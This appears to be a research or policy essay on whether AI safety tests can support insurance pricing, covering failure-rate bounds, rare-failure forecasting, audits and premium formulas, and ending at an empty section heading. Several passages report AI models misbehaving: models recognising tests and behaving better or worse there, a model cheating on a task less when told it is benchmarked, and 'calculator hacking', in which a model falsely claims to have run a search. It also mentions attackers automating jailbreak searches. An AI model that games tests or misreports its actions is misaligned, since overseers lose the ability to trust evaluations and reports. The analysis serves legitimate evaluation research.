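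Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks bears more directly on insurance. It found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms. On a pass-or-fail scale, a wrong refund and a wrong drug dose each count as one failure, although they cost very different amounts. The review also found that 81 percent of the benchmarks covered only risks that researchers already understood, and just two benchmarks looked for entirely unforeseen ones. Interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), one developer of safety benchmarks said she had often found them "quite lacking".

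### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a tester runs a system 1,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance is about 37 percent at a failure rate of 0.1 percent, so a clean result would be unsurprising, but only about 5 percent at a rate of 0.3 percent. Statisticians call 0.3 percent the 95 percent upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in twenty.

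For *n* runs, the bound is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

A failure rate of 0.3 percent would mean 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. The tester would need about 3 million clean runs to bring the bound down to one in a million. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic at OpenAI. A sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 0.003 percent of conversations.

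This may be good enough for ordinary losses. Suppose a company's chatbot has a million conversations a year and each failure costs $1,000. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the expected annual loss could still be anything up to $3 million, which is far too uncertain to base a premium on. After 100,000 such runs, it is at most about $30,000, which an insurer could include in the premium.

Catastrophic risk is much harder to measure by testing. Suppose people use a model 100 million times a year, any one use could cause a $50 billion loss, and an insurer wants to be confident that the chance of such a loss is below 1 in 1,000 a year. The failure rate per use would have to be below 1 in 100 billion. Showing that by testing alone would take 300 billion runs without such a failure, equal to 3,000 years of normal use.

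The formula also assumes that the tester detects every failure. If the scorer misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Independence is harder to achieve. The runs have to be a random sample of the conditions the system will face, and one run's result must not depend on another's. A tester might write 100 scenarios and reword each of them ten times. If the rewordings never change the result, the 1,000 runs count as only 100, and the bound on the failure rate is 3 percent rather than 0.3 percent.

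The assumption fails for attackers because they do not choose prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who samples 100,000 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of finding none that work. An attacker can run a program that tries prompts until one succeeds, then use that prompt ten thousand times and sell it. The failure rate in use can then rise far above one in a million, even though the model has not changed.

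### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

Testers can learn more from each prompt by running it many times. A prompt that fails to produce a harmful answer on the first try may still produce one in every 500 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts rises predictably as the set grows, and used this pattern to forecast failures in much larger sets.

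Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts succeeds once in 1,000 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 prompts succeeds once in 100. As powers of ten, these probabilities are 10^−3 and 10^−2. With ten times as many prompts, the number in the exponent has shrunk from 3 to 2, or to two-thirds of its former size. If it keeps shrinking by the same proportion, it will be about 1.33 for 10,000 prompts and 0.89 for 100,000. The riskiest prompt would then succeed about once in 22 tries and once in 8 respectively. In symbols,

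−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where *Q(n)* is the typical success rate of the riskiest of *n* prompts, and *C* and *k* are constants that the tester estimates. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using 100,000 generated prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. But the average error in these settings was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were off by far more than a factor of ten.

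An estimate that is accurate to within a factor of ten can help a developer decide whether to fix a problem before launch, but it is too imprecise for an insurer, who might charge a premium of $14,000 when the right one is $140,000. Jones and colleagues mostly measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring how likely it was to give useful instructions. They also assumed that people would send the same mix of prompts after launch as in the test and that attackers would not adapt. They extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, but going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

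Another approach is to train a program to find examples of a rare behaviour, so that testers can study them before launch. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for this on simple text patterns like profanity or a sudden switch of language. No earlier training method beat a baseline that first collects real examples by sampling the model repeatedly, then trains on them. Collecting those examples is impractical for a behaviour that occurs once in a billion conversations, because testers would need about a billion samples, on average, to find each one.

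### Comparing forecasts with real use

No published study seems to compare pre-release test results with later incidents or insured losses. The closest is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compares forecasts of misbehaviour with the rates seen after release. The team worked at OpenAI and studied the company's models using private data that outsiders cannot check.

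Their method starts with real ChatGPT conversations. They have the new model replace the old model's last reply, then use a third model to check the new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. The share of bad replies is their forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after launch. Once it has launched, they test the forecast by having the third model check the new model's real conversations in the same way. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, and tested earlier models retrospectively. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

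When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 percent of the time. For the same categories, predictions from OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, were correct 54 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. This comparison covers only a few categories of forbidden content, so neither percentage is precise. Even so, 54 percent is a poor result for the kind of test that developers have published at launch for years.

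The simulation's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. A simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, was about as accurate on average. The simulation was better mainly where the rates had changed substantially. An insurer could probably use the previous model's record for minor updates, but would need a better forecast when a new model behaves differently.

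The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. If each case had led to an insured loss, a premium based on the forecast would have covered about 5% of the claims. They attribute the error mostly to differences between the simulation and the live product, and they expect to reduce those differences.

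Calculator hacking also shows that misbehaviour can cause little loss. Few customers would sue over it, and most probably never noticed it. To turn a misbehaviour rate into an expected loss, an insurer would need to know how often a bad reply causes harm and how much that harm costs, and the study measured neither. The study also doesn't help much with catastrophes, because a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

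Outsiders can run a weaker version of the same test. Sheahan and Carroll replaced the private conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and predicted real misbehaviour rates to within a factor of about three on average for recent models. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most tied to agents. Insurers most need to predict these failures because agents can delete files or send money.

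### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. The equivalent assumption failed for car emissions tests when Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect a test and run more cleanly during it. An AI model can learn to distinguish tests from real use even if its developer doesn't intend it to, because the two often look different.

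In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models (from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest. A 2025 benchmark by Joe Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

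Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. The real conversations they used came from public sources and may be easier or harder to recognise than private ones.

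Williams and colleagues found a wider gap when they used OpenAI's own data. GPT-5.2 classified as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones, which is a strong argument for the method.

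A clean result is almost no evidence of safety in the worst case, where a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 98.9 percent of tests, only 11 of 1,000 clean runs would be evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate would then rise from 0.3 percent to about 24 percent.

It is less clear how much models change their behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's agent safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from a model trying to look good. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Correctly describing the test's purpose improved its results, while an incorrect description worsened them. A model that misunderstands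 the purpose of a test may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

An experiment with a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative.

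Anthropic has acknowledged that its Mythos 5 model shows significant awareness of being tested, which it does not always put into words. For Mythos 5.2, the company reported that this awareness appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, compared with 32–36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, nobody can correct the test results for it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

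### "Uncertainty rather than risk"

In June 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published a report prompted by Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners because it could find and exploit flaws in software. The report concludes that insurers will have to price uncertainty rather than risk if independent evaluators cannot test the most advanced models, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026).

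Here, an insurer faces risk when it can estimate the odds of a loss, and uncertainty when it can't. Uncertainty can raise premiums. If a company has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million, a well-informed insurer would charge it $14,000. An insurer that knows only that the chance is between 1 and 3 percent may assume the worst and ask for more than $30,000, which would drive away careful customers.

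Gallagher Re also objects to the benchmarks. Top scores on several are near the maximum, including about 95 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 98 percent on HumanEval, a programming test. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. In *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026), Ed Pocock, the firm's global head of cyber security, says insurers care about how models fail, how often, and whether the failures could be correlated across a portfolio. Gallagher Re wants tests with real-world inputs and active attackers, repeated as developers update their models.

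The complaint about high scores is the weakest part of the argument. GPQA Diamond and HumanEval measure knowledge and skill, so an underwriter could learn little about insurance losses from such tests even if harder versions spread the models' scores out again.

The point about correlation is much stronger, because a test of one system gives a failure rate for that system, and repeating such tests can't show whether a thousand customers' systems would fail on the same day. To find that out, testers would have to run the same fault or attack against many customers' systems at once and record which fail together.

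The argument about access is partly right. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did test Mythos, and found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well on the same cyberattack tests, so insurers could learn something about the danger from a similar model. Restricted release also means few policyholders can use Mythos in their own products. They could still be attacked by someone using a similar model, but estimating that risk depends at least as much on the attackers and on policyholders' own defences as on further tests of Mythos.

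### When a ranking is enough

A test can be useful even if its failure rate is unknown. A parent could use a thermometer without numbers to tell which of two children has the higher fever, and act on that. Many decisions about AI require only a similar comparison or a single alarming result, but others require a probability.

| Decision | Evidence it needs | What current tests offer |
|---|---|---|
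| Choosing the safer of two products | A ranking | Good if the difference is large, poor if it is small |
| Deciding which customers to inspect first | A ranking | Usually enough, since a mistake costs only time |
| Holding back a model for further checks | One credible sign of serious danger | Often enough |
| Setting a premium for ordinary losses | A failure rate and an average cost | Rates for some chatbot failures, often within a factor of five; little on cost |
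| Setting aside capital for a shared failure | A small probability and a correlation | Almost nothing |
| Declaring a catastrophe acceptably unlikely | An upper bound on a tiny probability | Out of reach by counting clean runs |

Rankings have limits too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the safest and least safe of their 13 models kept roughly the same rank whichever combination of prompts and scorer they used, but one model in the middle moved nine places. The three models with the least stable ranks were ones that developers had adapted for finance or medicine, as many businesses do before using a model. An insurer could use such benchmarks to turn away the worst applicants but would struggle to rank the rest.

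OpenAI's results show the same contrast. Sheahan and Carroll used public conversations to rank 11 models from several companies, and their ranking almost exactly matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's separate auditing tool. They caution that both methods may mostly reflect the models' general quality rather than the serious dangers Petri is meant to detect. But when Williams and colleagues used public conversations to predict which of two similar GPT-5 models would misbehave more in a given category, they were right only 64 percent of the time.

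An insurer can't set premiums just by ranking companies by risk. If it knows only that one company is riskier than another, it can't tell whether to charge them $9,000 and $19,000 or ten times as much. Developers' verbal ratings have the same drawback. In August 2026, after incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". An insurer can tell from this change that the risk has risen, but a rating of "low" could justify almost any premium.

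Deciding on a hold requires a much less precise estimate of risk than pricing insurance does. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a developer $100 million and would prevent a possible $50 billion catastrophe. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1 in 500. A regulator who thinks the chance is between 1 in 20 and 1 in 200 can order the delay without narrowing the estimate, but an insurer could not set a price across so wide a range. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview based on what it could do in tests, without publishing a probability that anyone would misuse it.

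Tests can still produce false alarms, as Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest, and an unnecessary hold deprives people of a useful product. Imposing a hold is also much easier to justify than lifting one. A single successful attack on a power company's test network may be enough to justify stopping a launch. If the developer then fixes the fault and reports 1,000 clean runs, the regulator still can't exclude a failure rate of 0.3 percent, and attackers will look for prompts the developer did not try.

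## Setting a price without past losses, and checking what developers claim

A life insurer can use the same mortality table for years because people's chances of dying at a given age change slowly. A table of AI losses would go out of date much faster. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can finish without human help doubles roughly every four months, or 64-fold in two years. Losses need not grow at the same rate, but a claim from two years ago would involve a system that could finish only much shorter tasks on its own. Customers also change their systems between renewals, so a price that was accurate at the start of the policy year may be wrong by the end.

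An analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) suggests how large the error could be. From 2023 to 2025, its index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while its index of AI usage grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per use fell by about 80 percent over the two years, so an insurer still using the 2023 rate in 2025 would have expected about five times as many incidents as occurred. The worst incidents also became more serious, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A loss table based on older data would have overstated how often AI fails and understated what the worst failures cost, and there is no reason to expect those errors to cancel out. Trout and colleagues, who published the analysis, consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions.

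The loss frequencies in the table would go out of date fastest, while some other parts would last longer. The cost of a data breach depends mainly on whose data leaked and what the courts award, so insurers can use figures from breaches that had nothing to do with AI. Trout and colleagues make the same point about copyright, arguing that a chatbot that reproduces a protected text exposes a company to much the same legal risk as an employee who does so.

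Insurers can estimate how often losses will occur by testing the product or by asking experts to fill in a model of how a loss would happen. They can also do without a frequency and estimate the cost of an imagined event.

### A premium built on tests

Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a failure, probability is the chance of a failure each time the customer uses the system, and exposure is the number of uses. The next three terms adjust for the system's design and safeguards, for the industry, and for accumulation risk.

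They give no numbers, so these are illustrative. Suppose a company's AI agent handles 2 million tasks a year, fails harmfully once in every 100,000, and costs the company $20,000 per failure. The insurer would expect 20 failures a year.

| Step | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $20,000 × 1/100,000 × 2,000,000 | $400,000 |
| System with good safeguards | × 0.8 | $320,000 |
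| High-risk sector, such as finance | × 1.5 | $480,000 |
| Accumulation risk | × 1.25 | $600,000 |
| Profit margin of 20 percent | ÷ 0.8 | $750,000 |

Trout and colleagues would estimate the probability of a failure from performance evaluations of the customer's own system. They would estimate its severity from records of past incidents and from red teaming, which shows how bad a failure could get. Public incident databases rarely record what an incident cost, so those figures would mostly have to come from insurers' own claims data.

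Insurers usually measure exposure by revenue or headcount, but two companies with the same revenue may use AI very differently. Trout and colleagues suggest getting usage figures from the company that supplies the model, much as some car insurers collect driving data from a device in the vehicle. Companies that use AI lightly would then no longer pay higher premiums to cover those that use it heavily.

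The system factor has precedents. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent after engineers' safety inspections, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security. But if the agent was tested with its safeguards switched on, the failure rate already reflects them, and an underwriter who also gave a discount for them would count them twice.

Suppose the only evidence about the failure rate is a test of 10,000 runs without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the rate in the example. Pricing at that bound would raise the premium to $22.5 million.

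The insurer could charge for its average estimate of the failure rate instead of the worst case. If it considered every failure rate equally likely before the test, that estimate would be about 1 in 10,000 afterwards, and the premium would be $7.5 million. That is still ten times the original price, and few customers would pay it.

More testing solves much of the problem for losses of this size. It takes 300,000 clean runs to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 100,000 and justify charging $750,000. If each run costs 10 cents, the extra 290,000 runs cost $29,000, a tiny fraction of the saving. Making the runs realistic and checking each result reliably is harder.

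The formula works much less well for rare, very large losses. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a single $4 billion loss also has an expected cost of $400,000, so the formula gives the same $750,000 premium unless the underwriter raises one of the factors. The accumulation factor is the obvious one to raise, but Trout and colleagues say it is the most uncertain. Its right value also depends on how many of the insurer's other customers use the same model.

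### Two working products

Munich Re sells its cover for underperforming models under the name aiSure. CSIS describes a case in which Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. This kind of cover needs a much simpler estimate than liability insurance, because the payout depends on a measurement rather than on whom a court finds careless.

Suppose a screening tool makes mistakes on 2 percent of applications in testing, and the policy pays if the error rate over the next 10,000 applications is above 3 percent. If the true rate stays at 2 percent, the standard deviation of the measured rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.14 percentage points, so bad luck alone would almost never push the result above 3 percent. The insurer is mainly covering the risk that conditions change, for instance because fraudsters invent a new kind of false document.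 It can learn little about that risk from a test on last year's applications.

The design suits narrow tools whose mistakes are eventually discovered. An agent that writes code, answers customers and moves money has no single error rate to put in a contract. Trout and colleagues expect such guarantees to make up a shrinking share of AI insurance. Trout's employer, AIUC, sells a broader kind of policy and so has a commercial interest in this prediction, but it seems reasonable if businesses keep moving from narrow tools to agents.

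AIUC also maintains AIUC-1, a standard for companies that build or use AI agents. To earn a certificate, a company has to pass an audit of its safeguards and management and reach set scores in tests by outside evaluators, who repeat the tests every quarter. Trout and colleagues compare the standard with three others.

| Standard | How often its publisher revises it | Minimum test scores? | What it requires on false output |
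|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 (International Organization for Standardization) | Every few years | No | No specific measures |
| AI Risk Management Framework (US National Institute of Standards and Technology) | Every few years | No | Recommends technical safeguards, all voluntary |
| STAR for AI (Cloud Security Alliance) | Unknown | No | A general check on invalid output |
| AIUC-1 | Quarterly | Yes | Specific safeguards, such as filters and visible citations |

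Trout and two co-authors of the comparison disclose that they work for AIUC. They also list the standard's drawbacks: it is more burdensome than the others, it keeps changing, and it has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. The last drawback matters most for insurance because it leaves accumulation risk unaddressed.

AIUC-1 sets minimum scores, which makes it more useful for pricing than a standard that requires only that a company run tests. Insurers most want to know whether certified companies make fewer claims, but AIUC first published the standard in 2025, so there has been little time to find out. Underwriters Laboratories is an older and more encouraging example. Property insurers founded it in 1894 to test electrical equipment that might start fires, and American electrical codes later required certification from such laboratories for some products. But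 AIUC has to keep rewriting its standard, while electrical standards can stay the same for years.

### Risk models filled in by experts

Testers can't safely stage some events that worry insurers, such as a criminal group using a frontier model to attack hospitals. Researchers instead break such an event into steps and ask experts about each one.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure for estimating AI risk using expert judgment. For each quantity in the risk model, such as the chance that an attacker writes working malware, the researchers choose a benchmark task as an indicator. Experts then estimate what the quantity would be if an AI system could do that task. After investigating and discussing the question, each expert gives a best guess and a range, a format meant to reduce overconfidence. The researchers then combine the estimates. The nuclear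 power industry also relies on expert estimates of this kind.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study with Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their example, an expert learns that a model can solve a task called Unbreakable and raises the estimated chance of successfully creating malware by 5 percent. They stress that capabilities are only indicators of risk and consider the method promising but in need of improvement.

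Suppose, as a made-up example, that criminals attempt 200 ransomware attacks a year on an insurer's customers. Experts put the chance of writing working malware at 20 percent, of then getting it into the victim's network at 10 percent, and of then extracting a ransom at 25 percent. Multiplying these gives each attempt a 0.5 percent chance of success, or an average of one successful attack a year. If each successful attack causes a $2 million loss, the expected annual loss is $2 million. If a new AI model raises the chance of writing working malware to 25 percent, the expected annual loss rises to $2.5 million.

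This result depends on five estimates: the number of attempts, the three probabilities and the cost. If each is too low by a factor of two, the expected loss is too low by a factor of 32. If the errors are typically that large but unrelated, some cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about five. Experts who read the same research and discuss the question together probably share some errors, so the error in the result is likely to be between these two factors.

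Insurance is hard to sell at a price that might be wrong by a factor of five or more. The model is more useful for finding which step of an attack matters. If AI helps with writing malware but barely with entering networks, an insurer can focus on its customers' network defences.

Expert surveys cover more risks in less detail. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the probability of each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for a range of AI risks over five years. They considered two scenarios, including one in which organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Participants needed two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions, which shows knowledge of the field but not skill at forecasting. The estimates also include harms, such as damage to democratic norms,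 that no ordinary insurance policy could cover. A government could use the results to decide which risks to tackle first, but an insurer would still have to work out how much of the harm would fall on its own customers.

### What would this scenario cost?

Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the government shares the cost of very large terrorist attacks, and insurers have to price hypothetical attacks for the Treasury. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes.

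Each year the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office publishes a detailed scenario for insurers. In the 2026 version, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malware. The office gives insurers the exact coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume the cloud service returns within a week. Insurers then estimate their total losses and divide them between themselves and the government. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

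All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. Carpenter and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 700 participants in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4–7 million a year to run.

In the exercise, insurers estimate what an event would cost if it happened, but not how likely it is. Suppose they agree that an AI catastrophe would cost $50 billion. If its yearly chance is 1 in 100, the expected annual loss is $500 million, and if the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is $5 million. Insurers can't determine from the exercise which of these figures to base the price on.

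It is much better at revealing accumulation, because an insurer has to find every policy that the event would affect and add up the claims. In an AI version, the Treasury might ask what would happen if a faulty update made a popular model give wrong answers for a week. Many insurers couldn't answer today, since they often don't know whether a customer uses AI, let alone which model. Forcing them to find out would be valuable even if their first estimates were poor.

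Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by playing down the least plausible catastrophes. That seems doubtful, because the Treasury chooses the scenario and insurers have to assume it occurs. They respond more convincingly to the objection that AI disasters are too strange to estimate, pointing out that insurers already study many of the consequences, such as a failed power grid or a long cloud outage, for disasters that don't involve AI. They concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, which would make it much harder to model than a bomb in one city. As a smaller step, Trout and colleagues suggest that the Federal Insurance Office could choose an AI-enabled attack as one year's terrorism scenario.

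### Who checks the inputs?

In the premium example, a buyer saves $6.75 million a year by convincing the insurer that the buyer's AI agent fails once in 100,000 tasks rather than once in 10,000. Insurers therefore need evidence from someone other than the buyer. Trout and colleagues note that customers often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose.

The number of tasks is the easiest input to check, because the model's supplier can count them. The supplier may also know which version of the model the customer uses and whether its content filters are on. The failure rate is harder to check, because a tester needs access to the customer's whole system. That access is harder to get when the customer is a frontier developer, which may regard its unreleased models and test results as secret. Legislators have concentrated on these developers.

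Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). A $3 million penalty is less than 0.6 percent of a covered developer's revenue for the previous year.

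*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that developers write their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and auditors check whether they follow them. A developer that promises little and keeps its promises will pass, while one with safer models may fail because it promised a great deal and fell short. The audit therefore covers less than an insurer would want to know, and its result doesn't provide a failure rate.

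An audit could still narrow the gap between what the developer knows and what the insurer knows. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, auditors must have access to all the materials they reasonably need, and their report must address whether the developer substantially complied. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), notes that no state body has an explicit right to see it. An insurer could refuse to offer cover until it had read the unredacted report, and so might learn more from the audit than the state does.

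New York's RAISE Act originally required an annual audit too, but the amended version dropped the requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must instead publish a report with each new model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclosing how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply even if it reports that outside evaluators did very little. California's law has no audit requirement either, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

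At the federal level, the main commitments so far are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord built around independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as self-regulation. In December, the companies agreed with the White House's AI task force that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and the auditors may arrive a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against.

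Independent verification organisations (IVOs) could have more influence on insurance. In the version that Trout and colleagues describe, governments license private bodies to check AI products against standards that those bodies write, and can revoke the licence. The checks are voluntary, and if a product passes, courts presume that its developer or deployer took proper care.

That presumption would lower the premium. If it halved the chance that a court held the company in our example liable, the expected loss would fall from $400,000 to $200,000, even if the agent failed as often as before. Injured customers would bear the difference. The saving is justified only if the checks are good enough that products that pass them are safer.

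CSIS, whose funder promotes IVOs, says that licensing IVOs and developing risk-assessment standards for their audits would turn AI underwriting "from guesswork into engineering". That is plausible for ordinary losses, where an IVO could confirm that 300,000 test runs took place and were realistic. It is too optimistic for catastrophes, because an honest IVO can't measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate either.

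Two of the bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, rely on IVOs. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*). According to DLA Piper, independent audits are also under consideration in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft.

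### The warning from credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to rate them. Many securities with top ratings later collapsed. The US Justice Department sued Standard & Poor's in 2013, alleging that it had knowingly inflated ratings to win deals from its rivals, and the agency settled in 2015. Standard & Poor's had called the suit "meritless" and said that other agencies had issued the same ratings at the same times (Bowie, *Will Ratings Rethink Restore Credit Confidence?*). The matching ratings are weak evidence of honesty, because all the agencies had the same reason to please the banks.

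AI auditors could face the same pressure. Developers hire the auditor under both the Illinois act and the White House accord, so an auditor known to be strict may lose business to a more lenient one. The act requires auditors to be independent and suitably experienced, which helps, but rating agencies were also separate companies with experienced staff. The presumption of proper care would make a lenient verifier even more attractive.

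The main reply is that insurers lose money when a certificate is wrong. Trout and colleagues regard this financial stake as an important way to keep auditors honest. If an auditor approves an agent that actually fails once in 10,000 tasks, the insurer in our example collects $750,000 but can expect to pay several million dollars in claims. The insurer would soon stop accepting that auditor's certificates.

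But investors in mortgage securities had money at stake too, and many relied on the ratings anyway. A financial stake helps only if the insurer can tell good auditors from bad ones and is willing to turn away customers with poor certificates. Both are realistic when claims are frequent, but an insurer that wants to grow may accept a certificate it doubts rather than lose the customer to a rival. AIUC both writes the standard and sells the insurance, so much depends on how large a share of the claims it pays itself.

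The reply is weakest for catastrophes. An insurer with a $50 million limit loses the same amount whether the damage is $50 million or $50 billion, so it has little reason to pay for an auditor who is especially good at finding catastrophic flaws. Revoking a verifier's licence doesn't help much, since the first clear sign of bad work might be the catastrophe itself. Legislators could make verifiers liable for their mistakes, much as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed a liability shield for rating agencies (Energy Risk's *Credit rating agencies*). That would make verifiers more careful, but an auditing firm would go bankrupt long before it paid for a $50 billion loss.

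## Incident reporting: what is counted and who must tell

Counting later incidents is the most direct way to check whether a certificate, test score or premium was right. Whoever counts them must first decide what qualifies as an incident.

A coding agent may have permission to delete a company's customer database. That permission is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. If the agent issues the delete command and an employee cancels it in time, that is a near miss. If the deletion goes through and the company loses its records, that is an incident. The company will make an insurance claim only if it has a policy, notices the loss and thinks the policy covers it.

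The number of claims can differ greatly from the number of incidents. A fault in a shared model may produce thousands of claims, while a loss smaller than the retention usually produces none. Some incidents are never counted. Trout and colleagues point out that a failing agent often keeps giving plausible but wrong answers instead of crashing. Many of the lawsuits that follow incidents end in private settlements, months or years later.

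### Counts and rates

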